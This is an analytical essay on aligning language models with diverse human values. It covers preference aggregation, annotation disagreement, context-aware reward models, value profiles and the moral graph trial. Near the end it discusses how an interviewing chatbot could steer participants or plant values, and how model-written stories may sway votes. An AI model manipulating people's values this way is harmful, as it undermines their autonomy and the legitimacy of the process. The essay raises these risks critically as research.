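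This explains why the average is convenient, but not why it is fair. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their average also relies on the kind of comparison between people that Sen discussed. It infers how much people care from how reliably they choose, so a careful annotator gets more weight than a hasty one who cares just as much.

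One of their examples shows what is at stake. Three equally large groups of users read summaries, and value them as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries narrowly win the Borda count despite having the lowest average. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But a developer who cares most about the worst-off users might be happy with a medium summary, because it gives everyone something, while either of the others leaves two groups with nothing.

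Shirali and colleagues show that this average can be learned from choices by having every type of user judge each pair and training only on the pairs where they all agree. With β still at 5, only about 2% of panels of four high-income users and one low-income user would be unanimous, but 95% of those would choose the aid information. The high-income users care little and occasionally all pick it by chance, while the low-income user almost always picks it.

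Training only on unanimous judgements wastes nearly all of the data. However, the paper proves that with more than three types of user, any direct training method that reliably finds the best policy has to discard every disagreement. As a more practical option, it suggests training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. In an experiment with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text, a standard reward model agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous judgements in 93.9%.

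### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Discarding disagreements can work badly with real ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They used several five-point scales, including one for toxicity. Raters of the same reply disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

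| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| All of them | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging did about as well as keeping all the ratings. This fits Sen's diagnosis, since an average, unlike a majority vote, reflects how strongly people objected to a reply. Five-point ratings also worked better than yes-or-no ratings, which reduced toxicity by 0.198.

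The amount of training data may explain some of the differences, since few replies had unanimous ratings. The study also measured a narrow outcome, toxicity as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and less toxic replies do not necessarily represent people's views better. Men in the study rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, so even an average depends on who the raters are.

Chua, Lee and colleagues argued in *Hidden Consensus* (June 2026) that it is a mistake to search for a single best reply. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either date can be acceptable, depending on what the person asking means. If developers keep only the more popular answer, the chatbot may never learn the other.

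Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three replies to each of 107 prompts. Three of them judged each prompt, and each could accept any number of replies. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. Picking one winner per prompt made the first reply look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the others. But majorities accepted the three replies for 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively, so support was nearly even.

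Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies, close to the 79% observed. So the figure does not show that people shared reasons for accepting the same replies, although some of their written comments suggest they did. The study is small and did not train a reward model, which would score every reply and might give two popular ones similar scores. The study does show that people often find several replies acceptable, which a forced choice between two replies cannot record.

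### The case for averaging

Averaging is useful when some decision has to be made, because it gives everyone's view some weight. The hospital needs a policy, and if people's answers aren't combined, the decision is left to whoever runs the ward. A chatbot has to respond even when it knows nothing about the user.

Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose one of two replies is better, and each annotator independently picks it 60% of the time. A majority of 101 annotators will then be wrong only about 2% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models, which generally rank replies by their average value if hidden context shifts people's scores at random, with the same distribution for every reply.

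Both results depend on the disagreement being random. If the forty who chose the family share a reason, surveying more people would not cancel out their answers like random errors. It would only make it more certain that they lose the vote.

A single policy can still allow patients to be treated differently. If the sixty respondents pictured patients like Anna's and the forty pictured patients like Ben's, a majority vote would have doctors tell every patient, while all hundred respondents might accept a policy of following each patient's request. But the hospital would have to know which patients the respondents had in mind.

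## Ways of recording context alongside a judgement

The hospital's record of Ben's answer contains only the question, the options and the words "family first". Distributional preference learning could show that something is missing from such records, but it couldn't identify what is missing. To find out, the hospital has to collect more when Ben answers. It can record the situation he is judging, facts about him, or the reasons he gives.

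### Stating the situation first

Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Ben's answer isn't basic, because he would tell the woman of sixty. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many, perhaps most, of annotators' judgements aren't basic either. They see this as one reason two annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons.

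Their method has two steps, which are to choose a context and then to judge the replies within it. Ben would contribute two records instead of one:

| Context | Preferred reply |
| --- | --- |
| A clear-headed woman of sixty has asked for the truth | Tell the patient |
| A frightened man of ninety has asked that his daughters deal with his doctors | Family first |

A reward model trained on such records takes the context as input along with the question, so it can score "family first" low for the woman and high for the man. If nobody states the context, the model can score the replies in each possible context and weight each score by how likely that context is.

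Pitis and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the result can be. Let z stand for a context, p(z) for its true probability, and Δ(z) for the true gap between the scores of two replies in that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. The error in the overall gap is then at most

Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures bad judgement within contexts, and the second measures bad guesses about which context applies. Suppose 60% of dying patients have asked for the truth and 40% have asked for their family to be told first. The true gap in favour of telling the patient is 4 for the first kind of patient and −4 for the second, so the overall gap is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. A model that has both gaps right but gives each kind of patient a probability of 50% will estimate an overall gap of 0. The first sum is zero, and the second is 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.8, which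 is the whole error. Recording what the patient asked for would help this model, but improving its judgement within each context wouldn't.

A context can also be too specific. If it reads "the right answer is family first", judging within it is trivial, but guessing which context applies is as hard as answering the original question. Stating contexts therefore helps most when one context settles many questions. For example, a patient's request might settle who hears about test results, treatment options and the prognosis.

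### The dataset of preference reversals

To test whether models can judge within a context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the context determines which reply is better. They call these "reasonable preference reversals" because each context is paired with another that reverses the preference. In one pair, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The reply about vitamins and history is better for a student writing for a nutrition class, while the one about sales is better for a student entering a business competition. Some contexts are short criteria for a good reply, while others describe the user's situation, from which the model has to infer what matters.

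A model that ignored the context would be right about half the time. The table shows how often four models picked the right reply. The last column is for Multifaceted Bench, a similar dataset from another team.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Small reward model, before training on reversals | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
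| Same model, after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

All four models did worse with scenarios than with criteria. This matters for the hospital, because "he has asked that his daughters deal with his doctors" is a scenario. The gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is the fairest measure of the training, since the model had not trained on that dataset. The examples are easier than real cases, because the researchers designed them so that people would agree about each one. In a check of 100 examples of each type, people matched the intended answers 97% of the time for one type and 95% for the other.

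### Whether models use the context they get

Context barely changes some models' judgements, even when it is explicit. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons and added an instruction to rate poor replies higher because they wanted bad examples. A model that followed this instruction would mostly disagree with the original preferences. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with them 88.3% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% with it. For the reward model trained on examples where context reverses the preference, agreement fell to 29.3% with the instruction.

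More recent results for small models support the same conclusion. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three models dilemmas in which each option fitted one of two opposing preferences, such as taking risks or avoiding them. The prompt stated which preference to follow, but the models picked an option that fitted it only 52% to 66% of the time on average.

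Training a model on only one of two conflicting preferences made it worse at following the other. One model trained only on examples of the first preference in each pair was right 85% of the time when the prompt asked for that preference and 35% when it asked for the opposite. Wang and colleagues then trained the models on both answers to the same dilemma, adding the two penalties together, which raised the three models' average accuracy to between 75% and 89%. Ordinary training on examples from both sides reached 60% to 87%, so much of the improvement came from having both sides in the data. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters and all three date from 2024, so current chatbots may well do better.

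Part of the problem may be how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction tuning, which teaches models to do what users ask, makes them worse at adapting to one person's subjective judgements, but models without this training are harder to use. Sorensen's alternative, trained on more than 40 datasets, improved both adaptability and ease of use. A hospital that records patients' requests should therefore check that its chatbot's advice changes when the request does.

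### Conditions that should not affect the answer

The order of the options on a questionnaire can affect what people choose, but unlike a patient's request, it should not affect what a doctor does. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a formal way to learn from people's choices when conditions like this order vary.

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by a pair, (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may influence the choice but doesn't affect how good the options are. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

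Suppose the hospital asks a respondent, Dora, about telling the patient, telling the family first and telling nobody. She chooses telling the patient when the questionnaire uses the phrase "being honest", and telling the family first when it uses "breaking bad news". She never chooses telling nobody when either of the others is available. This method therefore ranks both of them above telling nobody, but neither above the other. Without a record of the wording, her choices would look random, but this method keeps the part of her view that doesn't depend on the wording.

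Rankings of this kind cannot form a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, Dora could not choose any of the three, because each would be ruled out by another. But the more the wording sways her, the fewer options the method can rank.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in this way is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

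The method depends on recording each fact in the right place. The patient's request belongs in the description of the options, while the wording of the questionnaire is an ancillary condition and belongs in d. If the hospital also put the request in d, it would lose the pattern it needs. Anna's choices would no longer yield a ranking, because she would tell the woman of sixty but not the man of ninety. As with Broome's limit on splitting options, somebody has to judge which facts may reasonably change the answer.

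### Recording who is answering

Other researchers leave the question unchanged and record who answered it. Ben's record might then read: annotator 47, man, aged 58, Catholic, "family first". The annotator number lets the hospital link this answer to his others, which it must do to measure persistent disagreement, and his demographic details let it compare groups.

Three large datasets work this way. In DICES (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023, *DICES Dataset*), raters judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), people talked to chatbots about subjects they chose and scored the replies. The newest is Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

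| Dataset | People | Judgements | Recorded about each person or judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | 296 raters in the United States and India | Over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations | Gender, ethnicity, age group and country |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 68,371 scores in 8,011 conversations | Background, a self-written description of their values, and what they want from chatbots |
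| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Annotator's identity, and a written explanation for 44% of the judgements |

The strength of DICES is the number of people who judged each conversation. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That still left 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects have three to five.

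The majority judgement of these raters differed from that of an in-house safety expert in 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed problems the raters missed. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

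Researchers can use PRISM to check whether people disagree only because they ask chatbots about different things. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who had all asked whether God exists. People within such groups still rated the replies differently. In the American sample, the most popular of the 21 chatbots was people's first choice only 45% of the time, even though they compared it with just three others.

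Kirk and colleagues also used the background data to test how well a chatbot chosen by a narrow group suits other people. In their simulations, samples of 100 Americans picked the chatbot they rated highest. Compared with chatbots picked by a representative sample, those picked by white participants did at least as well for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. Averaging over everyone or leaving out ethnicity would have hidden this difference.

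### The options that people never saw

Recording details about Ben helps little if the options don't differ in a way he cares about. Suppose both replies recommend telling the patient, one gently and one bluntly. His choice shows which tone he prefers, but however much we record about his age or religion, we can't tell that he wanted the doctor to call the daughters first.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that this happens often, because chatbots are more alike than people are. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies selected to express different values. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might be about the support of their faith, and another about how healing takes time. People in every country varied widely along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The English replies of 21 language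 models almost all fell at the secular and self-expressive ends, and matched the preferences of only 41% of the American participants.

Developers usually produce options by sampling several replies from a model. When the researchers did this, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. They then asked the model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", and those shares rose to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to create the options for Community Alignment. They also found that standard training methods could not learn traditional preferences from PRISM's replies, although PRISM has more varied participants than most datasets. The two dimensions are very broad, so the technique may still miss narrower differences, such as Ben's concern about who deals with the doctors.

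### Giving stated reasons priority

The hospital could ask Ben for his reasons. He might write, "He asked for it to be done that way." If the hospital had assumed that everyone who chooses the family does so out of family loyalty, Ben's explanation would suggest a different value from the one the hospital had inferred from his choice.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, give priority to a person's explanation in such cases. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. So if people deliberated about a choice, their values should appear in the reasons they give for it. Someone who supports a subsidy for solar panels and mentions only the money it saves probably cares more about economic efficiency than about sustainability,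 even if most supporters of the subsidy care about sustainability.

They tested this on a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In 2020, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them wrote at least one explanation, giving 3,229 explanations in total. A language model identified the values in each explanation. The researchers compared five ways of estimating how each person ranked the values, including some that used only the points or only the explanations. Accounting for conflicts between a person's points and explanations brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators.

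The evaluators were not the participants, so this doesn't show that people would have recognised themselves in the results. A conflict can also mean that the language model misread the explanation. Liscio and colleagues propose going back to the people whose points and explanations conflict most, who could correct a mistake, explain further or change their choice. They simulated this by giving the language model the correct labels for those people's explanations first. This method improved the estimates about as fast as standard ways of choosing which examples to label.

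One weakness of giving explanations priority is that people leave out what they consider obvious. A supporter of solar panels may mention only money because she assumes everyone knows the panels are good for the environment. The method would then rank sustainability too low among her values. The hospital could avoid this by asking Ben about any value his choice suggests but his explanation omits.

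### Inferring a profile from past answers

Many datasets contain no explanations of people's ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to infer a person's values from the ratings themselves. One language model reads some of the person's ratings and writes a "value profile" in ordinary English. A second model reads the profile and predicts how the same person rated other items. In one example about refusing a vaccine, the second model predicted "moral" with 92% probability when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" with 94% probability when it put the collective good first.

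Sorensen and colleagues measured how much of the useful information in a person's ratings survives in a profile summarising them. They used the average penalty for wrong predictions, calculated as in reward model training. For example, the penalty might be 1.00 when the model has no information about the person, 0.80 when it is given the person's actual ratings, and 0.85 when it is given only the profile. The ratings would then reduce the penalty by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile would preserve 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%, of the useful information. In the four large datasets they tested, profiles preserved more than 70%.

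This is a share of what the ratings reveal, not of everything that matters about the person. In one of the four datasets, the researchers also treated each value, right or duty in a collection of moral judgements, rather than each person, as a separate "rater". The other three covered political opinions, hate speech and the safety ratings in DICES.

The researchers could also use the profiles to group people by how they judge. Assigning each DICES rater to one of two profiles, one highly tolerant of offensive language and the other sensitive to possible harm, preserved 60% of the information in the ratings. When the researchers used four profiles, ethnicities, genders and ages were spread almost evenly across the groups. In the political survey, by contrast, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method used no information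 about their politics.

A profile is a guess, unlike Ben's own explanation. If he chose the family in five questions about elderly patients, the first model might write "believes families should make medical decisions". But if all five patients had asked for their families to decide, it could equally have written "follows the patient's wishes". Sorensen and colleagues accept that several sets of values can fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, but Ben can read and correct a profile written in plain English.

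### Circumstances that nobody wrote down

Pitis and colleagues knew which context decided each answer in the examples they wrote themselves, but they had to guess it for real data. They took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' replies, and had GPT-4 suggest a context for each. Adding these contexts improved the predictions of nine models by between 1 and 8 percentage points. The reward model trained on reversals improved only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 saw which reply the person had preferred before suggesting the context, but a context produced this way may indirectly reveal the preferred reply.

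Asking Ben to describe the patient he pictured, as in an exchange of contexts, avoids this guesswork. But he may leave out important details, since he may not realise that other people would picture a different patient.

### How little group membership predicts

A person's background is easier to record than the patient they pictured when making a judgement, but it is a poor substitute. Blackhall and colleagues' survey of older people in Los Angeles shows how little background can add, even where groups differ a lot. Across four equally large ethnic groups, 54% of respondents wanted doctors to tell patients a terminal prognosis. Guessing the majority answer of each respondent's ethnic group would be right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for guessing "tell" for everyone.

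The results from value profiles are similar. In the five datasets with demographic information, knowing all of a rater's recorded characteristics generally improved predictions only slightly. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where party and ideology helped a lot. Xu and Jurgens report that the effect depends on the task. Political and racial attitudes are linked to how people judge toxic language, but demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement about whether two words have similar meanings. They also cite evidence that annotators' moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than the annotators' origins do.

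Background data is still useful for checking whether a policy serves some groups worse than others, as Kirk and colleagues did in their simulations. But the hospital should not use Ben's religion to infer what he thinks.

### Privacy

The more context a record contains about Ben, the easier it is to identify him. If the hospital records five age bands, two genders, five religions and four occupations, there are 200 possible combinations for 100 respondents, and many respondents will probably have a combination that no one else shares. Ben's colleagues might then recognise him and find out that his father died on the ward.

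Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes, searched the conversations for personal details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone. They say privacy risks remain because the conversations are sensitive. Value profiles may also expose beliefs that people never chose to disclose. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles, perhaps through interviews, so they can decide what to reveal. They also suggest replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. For the hospital, the safest approach may be to record a lot about the imaginary patient each respondent pictured and little about the respondent.

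### When people misreport their reasons

People may also be wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

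PRISM contains a milder sign of the same problem. Before talking to the chatbots, participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. Kirk and colleagues note that the task's design may explain some of this. People might also care about different things in a real conversation than they do in the abstract.

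Others may misreport their reasons on purpose. A respondent who wants to spare doctors an awkward conversation could claim to be protecting the patient because that sounds better.

The hospital can check a stated reason the same way it can check Anna's suspicion about the daughters, by changing the fact in question. Ben says he chose the family because the old man asked for that, so the hospital can describe the same man asking to hear everything himself and see whether Ben's answer changes.

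## Asking people which value is wiser in a given context

Suppose the hospital checks every respondent's reason in this way and ends up with a hundred reliable ones. It still has no policy, because some of the reasons conflict. Some respondents defend the patient's right to know first, while others defend the family's role. The hospital could adopt the most common reason, but that would just be another vote.

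Klingefjord and colleagues propose asking people to compare the values behind such reasons. Participants judge whether someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by the other has become wiser. Their answers go into a *moral graph*, which records which values people judge wiser than others in each context. The researchers want to use the graph to train chatbots, but a hospital could build one too.

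### From a slogan to a values card

First, a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 in the trial, interviews the participant. It shows them a question someone might ask ChatGPT, such as the Christian girl's question about abortion, and asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. People tend to answer with rules or slogans. For example, one participant wrote that the girl would be committing murder.

The chatbot then asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the participant has trouble answering, it can ask what good the rule protects, when the participant last lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It uses the answers to write a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. The list includes only things the person considers part of living well, so "whether the restaurant is open" would not qualify. Participants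 can ask for changes, and 97% of them ended up with a card.

At the hospital, Anna's card might be called "Following the patient's wishes" and list these items:

- *Requests* the patient has made about who should hear the news
- *Signs* that the patient wants to hear more, or has heard enough
- *Pressure* from relatives that may have shaped the patient's requests

Ben's interview might produce nearly the same list. A language model compares each new card with the existing ones and merges two cards if people following either would attend to exactly the same things. The hospital would then learn that Anna and Ben share a value, which their votes had not shown.

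Cards also describe values more exactly than names do. Klingefjord and colleagues show three different cards that people might all call "honesty". One is about how strong the evidence is for what one says, another about how the listener could misunderstand it, and the third about bodily feelings that show whether one means it. This precision helps when people mean different things by the same word, as Ragsdale found with "equality".

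### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B. They draw on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang to explain how this can happen. A may correct an error or omission in B, which Taylor calls an "epistemic gain", or it may be what Chang calls "more comprehensive", because it balances B against other things that matter. Edelman and colleagues give the example of honesty and tact, which often conflict. Someone who cares about respecting the person they are talking to may be able to tell when each should come first.

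Many changes of mind are not gains in this sense. In the trial, participants judged that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed to serve that aim better. But participants saw no such gain in moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moved from one to the other would have started caring about something else, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a "shift in focus".

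On this definition, people can agree that a change was an improvement without agreeing on an ultimate moral principle. But a change isn't an improvement just because someone no longer feels the need for a value. A doctor who learns to make decisions based on efficiency may stop caring about candour without having understood what candour was for. The definition includes no test for distinguishing this from a real gain, so participants have to judge for themselves.

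### Stories about changing one's values

People find it hard to apply this definition to two cards alone, so GPT-4 writes a story about someone moving from one value to the other. It picks two related cards, states what both are really about, and explains what the person has understood about the first value and how each item on that value's list changes.

In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator at first stuck to routines and felt exhausted. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of reading that took no discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and lasting route to achievement.

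Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the narrator became wiser, or answers "not sure". If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow, called an *edge*, from the old value to the new one. The edge holds only for a stated context, in this example "when motivation is an issue".

### How a value can win through indirect support

Suppose the hospital's hundred respondents produce three cards for the context "when a patient is dying". *Full truth* means attending to the facts a patient needs to plan. *Gentle honesty* means attending to those facts and to words that soften them. *The patient's lead* means attending to what the patient asks and to signs that they have heard enough.

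Forty respondents read a story about moving from full truth to gentle honesty, and 32 say the narrator became wiser. Another twelve read one about moving from gentle honesty to the patient's lead, and 10 say yes. The graph therefore has two edges:

full truth → gentle honesty → the patient's lead

| Card | People who wrote it | "Wiser" votes it received | PageRank score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
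| Full truth | 60 | 0 | 18% |
| Gentle honesty | 30 | 32 | 34% |
| The patient's lead | 10 | 10 | 47% |

Full truth would win a vote on people's own cards, and gentle honesty would win a count of "wiser" votes. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. It models a reader who starts at a random card and keeps following edges to wiser ones. At each step, the reader has a 15% chance of jumping to a random card instead, and always jumps after reaching a card with no outgoing edge. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends there. These are the usual settings, with every edge counting equally.

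Following the patient's lead wins because support for gentle honesty also counts towards it. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 post by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, defends this with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks a third person's value is wiser than hers. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgement on this subject, we can count Alice as supporting the third person's value too.

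But Alice's reason for preferring gentle honesty to full truth may not apply to the patient's lead. She might prefer gentle honesty because it still tells patients everything, only more kindly. The patient's lead lets a doctor say nothing if the patient never asks, so Alice might think it worse than full truth, and nobody asked her to compare the two. The argument also assumes that Betty is judging her own value, but people in the trial could vote on stories about values that were not theirs. Klingefjord and colleagues say that indirect support seems to hold for at least one step, and that it needs more research.

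The 2023 post treats this as a trade-off between legitimacy and wisdom. It proposes a setting that limits how far the method follows the edges toward a wiser value. At the most cautious setting, the method would count only direct votes.

### The trial

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work. Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts: the girl's question, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 edges.

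About 89% of participants felt well represented, 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. For comparison, the researchers ran two 300-person studies on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. Part of the difference may come from the interview, since Polis participants don't spend several minutes answering questions about what matters to them.

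The best-known result is that 89% of participants thought the outcome fair, but descriptions of this figure differ. In the paper's main text, participants saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. In an appendix, the figure is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that 89% found both the process and the output fair. The main text is probably the best guide because it describes what people saw and answered. Agreeing that one's card is in a fair position is much weaker than preferring the card that beat it.

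The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, also claims that Republicans and Democrats often started from different values and agreed that a third was wiser. To confirm this, the researchers searched the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values and each judged the same third value wiser than their own. Such cases show that individuals from opposing parties can agree in this way, but each case needs only one Republican and one Democrat, so they don't show that the two parties agreed as groups.

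### Four ways of handling a conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues say that the process could produce a coherent graph on such divisive questions because it handles conflicts in four ways:

- *Looking behind slogans.* Two people may repeat opposing slogans although the values that led them there do not conflict. The researchers give this as the main reason why conflicts are often illusory.
- *Separating contexts.* Two values may seem to conflict because one suits one context and the other another, as with Anna's and Ben's patients.
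- *Finding a balancing value.* If the conflict is real, both sides may agree that some third value is wiser than either of theirs.
- *Leaving a gap.* If there is no such value, the graph makes no recommendation between the two, and a chatbot trained on it would have to use its own discretion. This happened about 4% of the time.

The 4% does not mean that the process resolved 96% of the participants' disagreements. In the 2023 report, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped two of them because people disagreed about which value was wiser. That is about 3%, close to the paper's figure. A pair of values could count as a failure only if GPT-4 had first judged the two similar enough to write a story about them. There are 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values, and 100 edges cover fewer than 3% of them. Many of the other pairs belong to different questions or are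 unrelated. But some, like curiosity and a healthy family environment, could easily conflict for a parent, and the graph doesn't show which is wiser.

The claim about contexts is plausible, as the hospital's case shows, but the paper does not report how many conflicts disappeared once people separated the contexts. One of its results also fits the claim poorly. Participants saw a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and chose those they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values generalise to new situations. But if values depend heavily on context, cards about abortion should suit a question about rioters' weapons less well than cards written for that question. The website had picked cards similar to each participant's own,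 which may explain some of this result.

### A participant who objected to her card

The interview with the woman who began by calling abortion murder shows how the process gets from a slogan to the value behind it. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said her faith had matured since then. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs.

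She accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with everyone. When it asked if she was satisfied, she said no. It asked again about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot submitted the card without adding that condition.

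What the chatbot told her is hard to reconcile with the project's aim, which the 2023 report describes as a single model for people of every ideology and culture. Her objection also expressed a real conflict of values. She cared about religious truth for its own sake, so her concern meets Taylor's definition. The card replaced that concern with a respect for religion that people of any faith could accept.

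Klingefjord and colleagues present her case as a success. Her card belonged to a branch of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience. They also found that people whose first answers were more ideological felt just as well represented as others. This suggests most participants did not feel the chatbot was trying to convert them.

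The 2023 design post states openly that "white supremacy" is not a value by its definition, and that the interviewer should look for a motive others can relate to, such as protecting one's community. This filtering may be sensible for a chatbot meant to serve everybody, but because it sets aside commitments that others cannot share, some of the agreement the process finds comes from its own rules.

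### What the votes can show

GPT-4 wrote the stories that people voted on, and the researchers had instructed it to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A "yes" might therefore mean only that the story was convincing. The researchers could check this by having GPT-4 write the same change in reverse. For example, the narrator might drift from one enthusiasm to the next until a strict piano teacher shows her what regular practice can do. If readers also thought this narrator had become wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

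Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. They also defend using stories, arguing that readers see the reasoning behind a change before they judge it, as they would in a deliberation. But nobody in the story challenges that reasoning, whereas a participant in a real deliberation could object to the astronomy enthusiast that curiosity rarely helps people finish a tax return.

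The interview carries a similar risk. According to the design post, the chatbot could be "leading the witness", giving people cards that do not express their position or even planting values that suit whoever runs the system. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a further reason to take this risk seriously. Newer models could probably interview people better than GPT-4 did, but they could also write more persuasive stories.

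Each edge received few votes. Five hundred people reading three stories each gives at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges. Under the paper's rule, 8 votes out of 15 are enough. The 2023 report describes a stricter rule, which removes an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are widely scattered. This addresses the worry about narrow majorities well, but a sample of 15 votes can still miss a substantial minority. If 30% of the population rejected an edge, there would be a 13% chance that at most 2 of 15 voters did.

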